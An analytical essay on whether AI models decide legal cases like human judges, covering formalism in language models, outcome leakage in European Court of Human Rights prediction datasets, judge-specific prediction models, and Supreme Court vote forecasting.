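The South Dakota answer is also open to argument. The materials list several contacts for a court to weigh, including where the injury happened, and Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has only one correct result. One judge made a defensible choice of Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and all the medical treatment were in Kansas. GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota therefore shows that it always read an open-ended standard as if it were a rule.

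Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where both people lived, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one.

GPT-5 made no errors. GPT-4o made 21, all in South Dakota cases where it chose Nebraska law and the designers' answer was Kansas law, which has a cap. In 12 of the 21 explanations, it wrongly relied on where the parties lived at the time of the trial instead of the accident. Seven mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap as a reason to choose its law. The judges also leaned against the cap, applying it in 31% of cases when the designers' answers called for 46%. But none of the 17 judges who made the same choice as GPT-4o in South Dakota mentioned the cap, so if both were avoiding it, GPT-4o's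 explanations showed this more often.

### Where the formalism comes from

GPT-5 switched between Kansas and Nebraska law as the forum and the facts required. A model that had learned only to write like a judge would not have changed its decisions when the law changed, so GPT-5 was using the law it had read. The experiments don't show why it did so.

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports the explanation Eric Posner gave in the university's Ryerson Lecture on April 16, 2026. He said AI models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind real decisions. They may therefore imitate the language of judicial opinions without reproducing how judges actually decide cases. Posner and Saran write in their article that the models also learn from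 popular accounts of the law, and that the more sophisticated realist view is "drowned out by the syllabus of a junior-high civics course."

But GPT-4o had learned more than the official story. It could describe realism and pragmatism, and it predicted that judges with different philosophies would disagree about Horvat. So the explanation holds only if, when the model decides a case, the official story outweighs everything else it learned. Posner and Saran did not measure how much of the training text gave the official story and how much gave other accounts.

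Opinions record facts and outcomes as well as justifications. So if real judges favor sympathetic parties, the official-story explanation works only if the models did not learn that pattern in training. A model trained on the invented court's opinions could easily have missed it.

The main rival explanation is post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave properly after it has learned to predict text. A model trained this way may do what an appeals judge ought to do when told that it is one, whatever text it learned from earlier. *Silicon Formalism* allows for this and refers to what looks like a "rule-of-law guardrail". There is some sign of such a guardrail in GPT's response when Posner and Saran asked it to decide a case unethically. The response began with a lecture and surrounded the opinion with disclaimers.

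Katz and Zamir's finding that GPT-4o and two other models disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice is better evidence for post-training. If reading the official story had fixed formalism in the models, that instruction should not have worked so well. It's less clear why GPT-4o resisted the instruction to consider sympathy. Perhaps it followed the instruction literally, since it considered sympathy before rejecting it.

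Posner and Saran say their main conclusion would not apply to models fine-tuned or trained with human feedback. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with human feedback before releasing it, so Posner and Saran may mean further training for legal work.

The prompts may also encourage formalism. Most of the material in both cases, which included briefs, statutes and precedents, was argument about what the law required, and a model that continues a text will tend to continue in the same terms. The judges read the same documents, so the prompts alone can't explain why the models decided differently. But the judges also brought years of habits that weren't in the briefs. Models don't always reason by doctrine when a question calls for a layperson's judgment. *The Generative Reasonable Person* found that in negligence cases, models, like laypeople, tended to give more weight to what others do than to costs and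 benefits.

GPT-4o may also have learned to respect precedent from textbooks and student exam answers, which typically state a rule and apply it to some facts. Its decisions resembled the students', but most students discussed policy in their explanations and GPT-4o never did. If it had learned to decide cases from student writing, it should have picked up some of the policy arguments along with the respect for precedent.

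The differences between models are hard to explain by what they read alone. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 presumably all learned from many of the same cases and civics lessons, yet they scored 50%, 90% and 100% on the car accident case. Competence explains some of the differences. GPT-4o often failed because it looked at the wrong date, and newer models may seem more formalist partly because they make fewer such mistakes.

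### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Posner and Saran compared finished models and did not experimentally vary their training data. To measure the effect of that data, a researcher would need to take four copies of one model that has had no post-training and continue training each on a different account of the same court's cases, in equal amounts. The first copy would get the complete opinions, the second only the facts and outcomes, the third textbook discussions and student answers about the cases, and the fourth the opinions together with realist criticism of them. The researcher would then duplicate each copy, give the four duplicates identical post-training, and test all eight models on new cases, with and without legal materials in the prompt.

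If models learn formalism from the reasoning in published opinions, then even before post-training, the copy trained on complete opinions should follow precedent more closely and respond less to sympathy than the copy trained on facts and outcomes. If post-training causes the formalism, the copies should differ little before it and all become more formalist after it. If the prompts cause it, the formalism should fade when they leave out the legal materials.

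The court, which could be invented, would also need a known bias. Otherwise a model that ignored sympathy might be copying judges who ignored it too. The test cases should come from more than one area of law, because a gap that appears only in war crimes appeals would be little evidence of a gap in other areas.

### Which is the better judge

The judges' decisions in the war crimes case are hard to defend, because the differences between the two defendants were legally irrelevant. GPT-4o treated the two men alike, and anyone could have used the published law to predict roughly how it would respond to each precedent.

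Some of the judges' departures in the car accident case look like plain mistakes too. In South Dakota, 26 judges chose the wrong state by the designers' standard, and 14 of them wrote that the parties lived in different states, because they used the wrong date. Five of those 14 had chosen Kansas, where the cap applied, so they do not seem to have used the date as an excuse to avoid the cap.

Posner and Saran nevertheless think GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, mainly because it decided like law students, and few people would want law students as judges. This argument is weaker than they suggest. Students lack experience in finding facts, running trials and foreseeing the effects of rulings, so they could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's nationality.

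Their argument from the incompleteness of law is stronger. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a judge who can depart from a rule can avoid results that almost nobody wanted. The damages cap is a better example of this than anything in the war crimes case. Judges who avoided it may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down for violating the right to a jury trial. So a decision can depart from the law as written and still be close to what the law later becomes. That doesn't show that the judges were entitled to ignore the cap earlier, and people who think legislatures should set such limits will find their resistance troubling.

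Posner and Saran also discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicting this risk could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. A formalist can say that the judges did worse because they considered factors the law excluded, such as the seriousness of the charge. Posner and Saran reply that few important disputes depend on a single measurable quantity. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) published the AI model Claude's summary of their study. Claude recommended AI for cases where strict application of rules is desirable, and they inserted a note saying they doubted there were many such cases.

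Companies that sell AI judging are more optimistic. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote their own AI arbitrator as predictable, as good as human arbitrators and priced at $10,000 a dispute instead of $100,000. Predictability helps people plan their affairs, but it depends on which model decides. In the car accident case, a party who needed Wyoming's rule applied would always have won with GPT-5 and always lost with GPT-4.1. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and differed from people's. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes choosing a model for legal work as choosing among "competing philosophies of contract" and suggests that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes name the model in advance.

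Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to a narrower use of models, as evidence of the ordinary meaning of words in a law. In one insurance case, a federal appeals judge asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Supporters say such queries replace a judge's intuition with data. Pruss and Allen answer that the judge still has discretion over how to find the meaning, and that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment. They also argue that even a model that perfectly predicted ordinary people's answers would lack democratic legitimacy, because nobody gave those people, or the model, authority to say what the law requires.

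Their argument about discretion is stronger for a model that decides whole cases. A formalist model moves discretion from the judge to the people who choose the model, its settings and its instructions. Those people have some control over the result, and the losing party may never learn that a different choice would have reversed it.

Making the model more like the judges would not solve this. As Posner and Saran point out, an AI that fully matched human judges would decide cases like a realist and write opinions like a formalist. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting this from a machine, although their evidence suggests that democracies already accept it from judges.

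## Predicting the European Court of Human Rights from its own statements of fact

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. Many researchers have trained models on only the facts and outcomes of its cases, as Llewellyn and Oliphant's realism suggests, and some report scores above 90%. But the facts usually came from the court's own judgments, which it finishes writing after it has decided.

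### How the court puts a judgment together

Most cases begin with an application from an individual. The court rejects the great majority as inadmissible, for instance because they arrived too late. It sends about 15 to 20% to the government concerned, according to Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. The document it sends, called a communicated case, summarizes the facts as the applicant describes them and lists the court's questions for the government. In one from 2014, the court asked whether Hungary had treated prisoners inhumanly by keeping them in cramped conditions. The government then replies, the court investigates, and the judgment often comes years later.

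*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) describes the layout that the court's rules prescribe for a judgment. A section on procedure covers the application's path through the court. "The facts" sets out what happened to the applicant, what the national courts did about it, and the relevant national law. "The law" gives each side's arguments and then the court's reasoning. The operative provisions at the end give the court's decision on whether the state violated the Convention.

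Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that the court's staff draft the facts while a case is still going on but do not finalize them until the court has reached its decision.

### What the first system found

Aletras and colleagues collected 584 cases about torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They chose the cases so that the court had found a violation in half of them. They removed the operative provisions, counted common words and short phrases in the other sections, and trained a support vector machine on the counts. This is a fairly simple program that gives each phrase a weight for or against a violation. The best version, which also used groups of related phrases, matched the court in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

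The program was about 76% accurate when it used only the circumstances of the case, which make up most of the facts section, but only 62% accurate when it used only the law section. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, since the facts seemed to matter more than the legal arguments. That inference is weak because, as they acknowledge, many of the cases (360 of the 584) had no law section for the program to read. Facts would also predict outcomes if the judges followed the rules perfectly, because in cases about the same rule only the facts differ.

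Aletras and colleagues also acknowledged that the court might word the facts to fit the outcome it preferred. They expected the effect to be limited, because the court takes most of its facts from national courts, it has to appear neutral, and the parties rarely object to its account. These are good reasons to think that the facts are accurate and not glaringly one-sided, but a court can still reveal the outcome by choosing which true facts to include.

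### How the outcome gets into the facts

Outcome leakage means that a model's input contains information about the answer that nobody would have when making a real prediction. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the facts in a judgment are prone to it. The two sides give competing accounts and revise them in response to each other, and witnesses may change their stories. The court then decides whom to believe and reports only the facts that matter under the rules it applies.

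The legal expert who worked with Santosh and colleagues noticed a pattern of this kind. In its judgments, the court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it finds that a state failed in its duty to protect someone, and their efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention when it finds no violation, even though both descriptions could be true of the same country.

The invented court can show how much this might distort a score. Suppose its judges described whatever made a defendant sympathetic only when they had decided to reverse. Those details would appear in 350 of the 1,000 opinions, all of them reversals. A model that predicted reversal whenever it found such details, and affirmance otherwise, would be right in 87.5% of cases, compared with the 72.5% that anyone could achieve at best from the facts known beforehand. But whenever a lawyer's description of a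 pending case mentioned a client's sick child, the model would predict reversal, and it would be wrong 30% of the time.

### The same cases before and after the decision

Medvedeva and colleagues used communicated cases to look for this problem in real data. They trained and tested the same kinds of model on two descriptions of the same cases, one from the facts section of the final decision and the other from the communicated case.

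They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision (P) is the share of the cases labeled as violations that really were violations. Recall (R) is the share of the real violations that the model found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either of them is low. Medvedeva and colleagues also calculated F1 for the cases without a violation and averaged the two.

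Their best-known result comes from H-BERT, a language model that processes each paragraph of facts separately and then combines them. After training on cases decided through 2018, it scored 0.92 on the facts from 540 final decisions of 2019, but only 0.64 on the communicated versions of those cases. On the communicated versions, its precision for violations was 0.72 and its recall was 0.63. Its F1 was 0.67 for violations and 0.61 for the other cases, which average to 0.64. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "violation".

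The result for 2019 is also the most extreme, as the scores for other years show. (SVM stands for support vector machine.)

| Year of decision | H-BERT, final facts | H-BERT, communicated case | SVM, final facts | SVM, communicated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
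| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the three years before 2019, H-BERT scored 16 to 18 points higher on final facts than on communicated cases. In 2020 the gap reversed, because the score on final facts fell sharply while the score on communicated cases hardly changed. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a change in the length, vocabulary or format of the decisions but could not explain the fall. The models may have relied on a drafting habit that the court abandoned, but nobody has identified one.

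Leakage probably does not account for the whole gap. A communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the final facts also reflect the government's reply and the court's investigation. A model may therefore do worse on communicated cases partly because they leave out information that the judges later had, an objection Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) raise in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. The final facts are also slightly longer, but Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation. When they cut the final facts to the length of the communicated cases, the support vector machine did about as well as before. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. That is plausible, but a proper test would need all the material the judges had before they decided, including the government's evidence.

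### Twelve papers out of 171

Most researchers have not made this comparison. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions, and found only 12 that used data available before the decision. Seven of those 12 used text. In three more papers, the data were private, and they couldn't tell whether the data had been available before the decision.

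The papers with suitable data reported much lower scores. Only one of those that used text exceeded 70% accuracy, reaching 75% on communicated cases. A later study with similar data got 65 to 68%. Studies of US cases reported 67% from plaintiffs' claims and 61% from complaints. Among papers that used text from judgments, one reported 98% for the European Court and another 99% for French courts.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "predict", which in machine learning can mean assigning any label, even to a past event. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes identifying an outcome stated in the text, categorizing past judgments by outcome, and forecasting, which is the only one of the three that helps a lawyer whose client is still waiting for a decision.

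A high score can also come from a set of cases in which one outcome is much more common than the other. In *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, O'Sullivan and Beel (2019) tested their models on judgments with the same proportion of violations as in the past. The models were right 69% of the time, even though they used text from the judgments. Always choosing the more common outcome for each article of the Convention would have given the correct outcome 87% of the time.

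Better designs are possible where courts publish their files. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) makes a new forecast at each document in a case, using only what a litigant could have known by then. It excludes everything filed on or after the day the final result was filed, and it tests the model on later cases than it was trained on.

### Removing the misleading cues

When only judgments are available, a researcher can try to remove details that give away the outcome. Santosh and colleagues found some surprisingly crude ones in a widely used dataset of about 11,000 European Court cases. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were inadmissible applications that the dataset counted as non-violations. The facts in these cases almost always open with a stock sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Full judgments put that information in the procedure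 section, which the dataset left out. The paragraph numbers in the facts also differ, because a full judgment uses the low numbers for its procedure section.

A model could therefore recognize many "non-violations" without learning anything about human rights. Santosh and colleagues trained a model on cases that included paragraph numbers. When they deleted the numbers from the test cases, its F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.51. Inserting the word "represented" into a case where the court had found a violation could reverse the prediction. Similar cues may have contributed to H-BERT's 0.92, since Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible cases as non-violations. Their H-BERT used only the first eight paragraphs of facts, which are generally about the applicant and the procedure.

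To remove such cues, Santosh and colleagues first deleted the paragraph numbers. They then trained small decision trees to find words that predicted the outcome, removed those words and repeated the process to find more. An expert on the court sorted the words into legally relevant ones and distractors. Finally, they trained the main model together with extra classifiers that tried to work out, from its internal representation of a case, which country was involved, how long the text was and which distractors it contained. The main model's training minimized

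L(outcome) − λ L(distractors),

where each L is a penalty for poor prediction and λ sets how much the distractors count. This quantity falls when the main model predicts the outcome well and when the extra classifiers do badly. Training therefore pushes the model to discard information about the distractors.

Santosh and colleagues then checked whether the model relied on the paragraphs an expert considered relevant. If the expert had marked five paragraphs in a case, they took the five that most influenced the model and counted how many matched. When the task was to predict whether the court had found any violation, the share that matched rose from 30% for the original model to 34%, compared with 28% for paragraphs chosen at random. When the task was to predict which articles the state had violated, it rose from 40% to 46%, compared with 37% at random. Both gains are small and were measured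 on 50 cases each, and the models' predictions were about as accurate as before. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model partly switched to other misleading cues they had not found.

The expert marked paragraphs in a text that the court had finished after deciding. Even a model that picked exactly the same paragraphs would therefore be reading the court's account as a lawyer does, rather than forecasting the decision.

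Watson and colleagues tried a similar cleanup on 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals, using summaries of the facts in the tribunals' decisions. A language model looked through 5,000 three-word phrases and flagged 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". A model trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had the same summaries. But a model trained without those phrases did almost as well as one trained on everything.

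Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments still contain useful information after such a cleanup. They may be right, but the flagging was rough. On a sample of 30 phrases, it agreed with one legal reviewer 67% of the time and with the other 53%. A list of phrases also can't remove leakage from the tribunal's choice of which facts to report.

### Evidence that a lawyer would not recognize

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled as non-violations in an older dataset were actually non-violations, and built a new one. They trained a model on the facts from 3,146 judgments, half of them with violations, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They used two automatic methods to extract the fragments of text that had led to its predictions.

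A good extraction should pass two tests of faithfulness. If the model receives only the fragments, it should stay about as confident in its prediction (sufficiency). If it receives everything except the fragments, its confidence should drop (comprehensiveness). The better method, MaRC, scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random fragments. ISR scored 0.28 and 0.62, barely better than random on sufficiency.

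A legal expert then judged whether the fragments from ten cases supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to establish one. MaRC's fragments met neither criterion in seven cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Many were scraps such as ". f . and the" or parts of dates. Another expert's selections for the same cases were whole paragraphs that formed a coherent story.

So an explanation can be faithful and still be useless as a legal reason, but the evidence that these explanations were faithful is mixed. When the model had to classify cases from MaRC's fragments alone, its F1 was 0.58, not much better than the 0.51 it got from random fragments. The extracted fragments may therefore show that the model relied on legally meaningless cues, or that the methods failed to find what it relied on. The human selections are not a neutral standard either, because the expert who made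 them knew that the court had found a violation.

### Newer models and stricter datasets

Models that write out their reasoning seem to avoid the problem of unreadable scraps. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on recent freedom of expression cases. They gave it the facts and relevant national law as they appear in the judgment, and a list of the precedents the court had cited, which nobody would have had before the decision.

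Without detailed guidance, GPT-5.4 was right in 82% of 22 cases. With either step-by-step instructions from a legal expert or a method it had derived from the court's official guide, it was right in 77%, which is one case fewer and the same score as always answering "violation". Three law students rated how thoroughly the written analysis covered each step of the court's test, and the expert's instructions raised the average from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the prediction was correct.

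Only five of the 22 cases were non-violations, too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 picked up any leakage from the facts. The test does show that a thorough legal analysis is poor evidence of a correct forecast. The analyses missed some practical points. In one case, Raina and colleagues found that the model had overlooked a point the court accepted, that prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages.

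*AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) sets out requirements for a better dataset. The input must not reveal the outcome, openly or through details such as how the court applied the law. The task should be hard for current models, but human experts should score close to 100%. Legal experts should also mark the passages that most influenced the outcome. The paper's own dataset contains 471 negligence cases, mostly from US appeals courts. Law students separated the facts, the earlier proceedings, the precedents, the court's application of the law and the outcome in these cases.

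This separation shows how much a model gains from reading the justification. Given only the facts and earlier proceedings, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.48. Adding the precedents did not help, but adding the court's application of the law raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.70. Sesodia and colleagues describe this last task as closer to extracting the outcome than predicting it.

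They admit that even their facts come from opinions written after the verdict, but argue that appeals courts present facts neutrally because the parties no longer dispute them. Lu and Chen's results cast some doubt on this, since a model could often infer a judge's party from the opening of an appeals opinion. The requirement that experts score close to 100% is also hard to reconcile with the ban on leakage. If a respectable judge could decide a case either way, nobody can predict the result with near certainty from what was known beforehand. An expert who scored close to 100% on such cases would probably be inferring the outcome from the text.

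Deleting the section called "the law" therefore doesn't remove all of the court's justification, because the way the court presents the facts is part of its argument for the result. High accuracy on those facts may measure how well a model reads a justification, and only partly how well it predicts judges. A developer who wants a model to learn how judges actually decide needs the applications, replies and evidence they had before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride would still allow training on judgments if every test used only documents from before the decision. A model that had learned to rely on the court's account would then lose its advantage, and its score would measure how well it predicts cases that are still open.

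## Models trained on the decisions of individual judges

The European Court studies treated a whole court as one decision-maker. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, trained a separate model on the decisions of each of 13 French appeals judges to see whether they decide the same kind of case differently. In France, using judges' names to analyze, compare or predict what they do is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so the paper uses invented names such as Orillon and Faubers.

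The data are 18,937 rulings, one per child, from 10,306 cases about where children should live after their parents separate. The judges placed 67% of the children with the mother and 22% with the father, and ordered shared residence for the rest. Each of the 13 judges made more than 300 of these rulings. A general model learned from the remaining 11,975 rulings by all the other judges.

Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, filled in a form for each ruling with facts such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse or addiction, and the parents' jobs and housing. Three standard prediction programs then learned to predict the outcome from the form. Zambrano scored them by F1 averaged over the three outcomes, so a program that always answered "mother" would score badly.

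The best judge-specific model, trained on Orillon's rulings, scored 92.85%, and the general model's best score was 82.63%, but these scores came from different programs and different cases. Orillon's model was tested on only 63 rulings, all by Orillon, while the general model was tested on 2,376 by other judges. In a second run, which used the same program for both models and a different balance of outcomes in training, Orillon's model scored 86.54% and the general model scored 88.59% on the same 63 rulings.

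It is fairer to compare models on the same judge's cases, and Zambrano reports those results too. Across 13 judges and three programs, the judge's own model beat the general one in 31 of 39 comparisons. These are the averages for the random forest, a program that combines many small decision trees:

| Model | Average F1 on a judge's cases |
|---|---|
| The judge's own model | 84.6% |
| The general model | 79.2% |
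| Another judge's model | 78.5% |

### A personal pattern, or something else

These judges all apply the same law, which gives them a lot of discretion. The French Civil Code lists factors that a judge may consider, such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but does not rank them. If every judge weighed the factors the same way, the general model should have done best, because it had 15 to 39 times as many rulings to learn from. It usually did worse, which suggests that the judges weigh the facts differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly concludes that judges follow different rules and so produce different outcomes in similar cases.

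However, a model trained on another judge's decisions scored only six points lower on average, so most of what a model learned from one judge also applied to the others. Some of this overlap comes from the law, because French judges may grant only what one of the parties has asked for. The parents' requests and the child's wishes were by far the most useful entries on the form, and without them the score of Faubers's model fell from 81% to 51%. The judges seem to differ more on practical matters such as work and housing, which accounted for 31% of the random forest's predictive power for one judge and 9% for another.

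Eight of the 13 judges were the only one from their court, so their models may have learned the customs of Grenoble or Bordeaux, for example, rather than the judge's own habits. Two pairs of judges allow a better test, because one pair sat only in Caen and the other only in Lyon. When the random forest trained on one judge in a pair was applied to the other's cases, it scored between 2 and 10 points lower than the other judge's own model, and 5 points lower on average. Scores fell about as much between judges in general, which counts against the idea that the models learned local customs. But the test sets were small, and the judges in each pair mostly served in different years.

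A more serious problem is that the data have one ruling per child, and siblings have the same parents and usually go to the same home. Each judge's test set is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child and not by family. If so, a judge's own model was sometimes tested on a child whose sibling was in its training data but not in that of the general model or the other judges' models. This could explain much of the six-point advantage even if all the judges decided alike.

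The forms may also contain errors, because Zambrano checked only the outcomes that Llama extracted, comparing them with 500 rulings labeled by hand. Llama took the other facts from finished rulings too, so they may leak the outcome in the same way as the European Court's statements of fact, even though a lawyer could know most of them in advance.

Leakage can also look like a judge's personal way of deciding. Suppose one judge mentions a father's housing only when she lets the child live with him. A model trained on her rulings would rely heavily on housing because of how she writes, and it would do worse on the cases of colleagues who always mention housing.

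Other researchers have used the judge's identity directly. Zambrano recounts an experiment by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a model given only the judges' surnames predicted European Court outcomes with 65% accuracy. If cases don't reach judges at random, though, a judge's name also carries information about the cases. Zambrano also describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of asylum decisions, in which the judge's identity was one of the strongest predictors, but vulnerable applicants went disproportionately to judges who rarely granted asylum.

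*Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (2026) avoids some of these problems by fine-tuning the same language model with and without the judge's identity in the prompt. Both versions can then learn from the same cases, so a difference in accuracy is easier to attribute to the judge. Showing that the judge caused the outcome would still require randomly assigning cases to judges.

### Nine small models of the Supreme Court

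Hamilton (2023), in *Blind Judgement*, tried to learn from judges' reasoning, which a form leaves out. The study fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, one for each of the justices who served together on the US Supreme Court between 2010 and 2016. Each copy learned first from the Court's unanimous cases and then from its own justice's opinions. In a test, each model received the area of law and a short description of what the appealing party wanted, wrote an opinion, and then gave a decision. The majority of the nine decided the case.

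On 96 cases that Hamilton had kept out of training, the simulated court matched the real one 60% of the time. A single model trained on the majority opinions managed 54%. The models for individual justices scored as follows:

| Justice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Samuel Alito | 65% |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg | 62% |
| Clarence Thomas | 59% |
| Stephen Breyer | 58% |
| John Roberts | 57% |
| Elena Kagan | 56% |
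| Anthony Kennedy | 54% |
| Sonia Sotomayor | 51% |
| Antonin Scalia | 50% |

Hamilton found that the models did better for justices who were less willing to overturn precedent and concluded that conservative justices are more predictable. But with only 96 cases, the scores of nine equally good models would vary about this much by chance. The 60% score is barely distinguishable from a coin toss. It may also be too high, because the case descriptions came from the summaries that the Court publishes with its opinions.

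The models' opinions cited precedents that don't exist, yet the models predicted votes better than chance without coherent legal reasons. A model can do this by learning that a justice tends to side with the government in a certain type of case, whether or not the justice had good legal reasons for each vote. The result therefore doesn't support Hamilton's inference that the real Court's decisions may not always rest on coherent legal reasons.

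The design also assumes that the justices recorded their reasons honestly, as Hamilton acknowledges. Each model had to write the opinion before the decision, so it could reach a vote only through the kind of argument the justice publishes. As with the invented court, unstated reasons could still affect how often the model wrote each kind of argument, but a few hundred opinions and a few words of description would give it very little information to learn this from.

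### Writing like a particular judge

Newer models are far better at writing like a judge. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned models to reproduce the reasoning of individual judges who write in Hebrew. Each model first learned to predict the next word in its judge's decisions, then learned to answer questions that other models had generated from those decisions. This combination produced text closer to the judge's own in wording, style and meaning than the alternatives did. *JudgeMeNot* describes the output as indistinguishable from the reasoning of human judges.

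PaperNotes' *JudgeMeNot*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes a test of this claim. A program that tried to tell the generated text from the real text was right 49.8% of the time, no better than guessing. The same kind of program told two human judges apart 84.3% of the time. So the judges have recognizable styles, and the models seem to have captured them.

These measures can't show whether a model would decide cases as its judge does. Lexical similarity counts the words or short phrases that two texts have in common. Suppose a judge wrote:

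"The father's night shifts would not prevent the child from living with him."

Suppose one model reproduces the judge's sentence without the word "not", and so gets the case wrong. All 12 of its words appear among the judge's 13, so its F1 score based on shared words is 96%. A second model writes, "His job at night is no reason to keep her elsewhere." This reaches the judge's conclusion, but it scores 8% because the only word it shares with the judge's sentence is "night".

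Stylistic similarity compares features such as how often each part of speech occurs, and one missing "not" hardly changes those. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of what the texts mean, which would help the second model. But two sentences about the same father, job and child are similar in most of their meaning, even when they reach opposite conclusions. The problem is worse in long passages, where the few words that settle the case affect the score as little as they affect training. A model of the invented court that copied its prose and affirmed at random would score almost as well on all of these measures as one that also got the decisions right.

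The questions may also give away the answer. A question written to fit a sentence in a decision, such as "Why were the father's shifts not an obstacle?", already contains the judge's conclusion. According to PaperNotes, the method works with individual claims and does not model the reasoning of a whole case.

To find out whether a model has learned a judge's decision pattern, a researcher would have to give it the files of new cases and compare its rulings with the judge's, as Zambrano did with the forms. Cases on which two judges tend to disagree would be the most useful. If the two judges' models gave the same rulings on those cases, each in its own judge's style, they would have learned only how the judges write.

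### What carries the best Supreme Court forecasts

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to predict Supreme Court justices' votes, using about 9,000 votes cast in the terms from 2010 to 2023. For each justice and case, the model receives a structured summary of the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument, and gives a probability that the justice will vote to reverse. The inputs exclude the Court's own opinions, so their account of the facts can't reveal the result.

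In the 2024 term, which Stiglitz kept out of training, the model correctly predicted 74% of votes and the outcomes of 82% of 56 cases. People on a prediction website, who could read the news and wait until just before the decision, were right on 81% of votes and 76% of cases. The Court chooses its cases and mostly takes those it expects to reverse, so always predicting "reverse" would have been right for 65% of votes and 73% of cases.

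Stiglitz also trained a version without the oral argument. It predicted 70% of votes and 71% of cases, so on cases it did slightly worse than always answering "reverse". The full model's entire advantage over that rule, five cases out of 56, therefore depended on the argument. For votes, the other material added about five percentage points to the rule's accuracy, and the argument added another four.

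The results by justice look different once the simple rule is taken into account. The second column below is calculated from the precision and recall Stiglitz gives for each justice.

| Justice | Stiglitz's model | Always "reverse" |
|---|---|---|
| Sonia Sotomayor | 86% | 68% |
| Ketanji Brown Jackson | 86% | 71% |
| John Roberts | 77% | 73% |
| Brett Kavanaugh | 74% | 74% |
| Elena Kagan | 71% | 66% |
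| Neil Gorsuch | 70% | 55% |
| Clarence Thomas | 70% | 59% |
| Amy Coney Barrett | 70% | 66% |
| Samuel Alito | 67% | 56% |

Stiglitz expected the most ideological justices to be the easiest to predict, and was surprised that Thomas and Alito were among the hardest and Roberts and Kavanaugh among the easiest. But Kavanaugh voted to reverse very often, and the model predicted his votes no better than a simple rule that always guesses a vote to reverse. The model beat that rule by 11 points for Thomas and Alito, by 14 to 18 points for Gorsuch, Jackson and Sotomayor, and by 5 points or less for the others. These gains fit the ideological explanation better than Stiglitz thought, though with about 56 votes per justice, small differences mean little.

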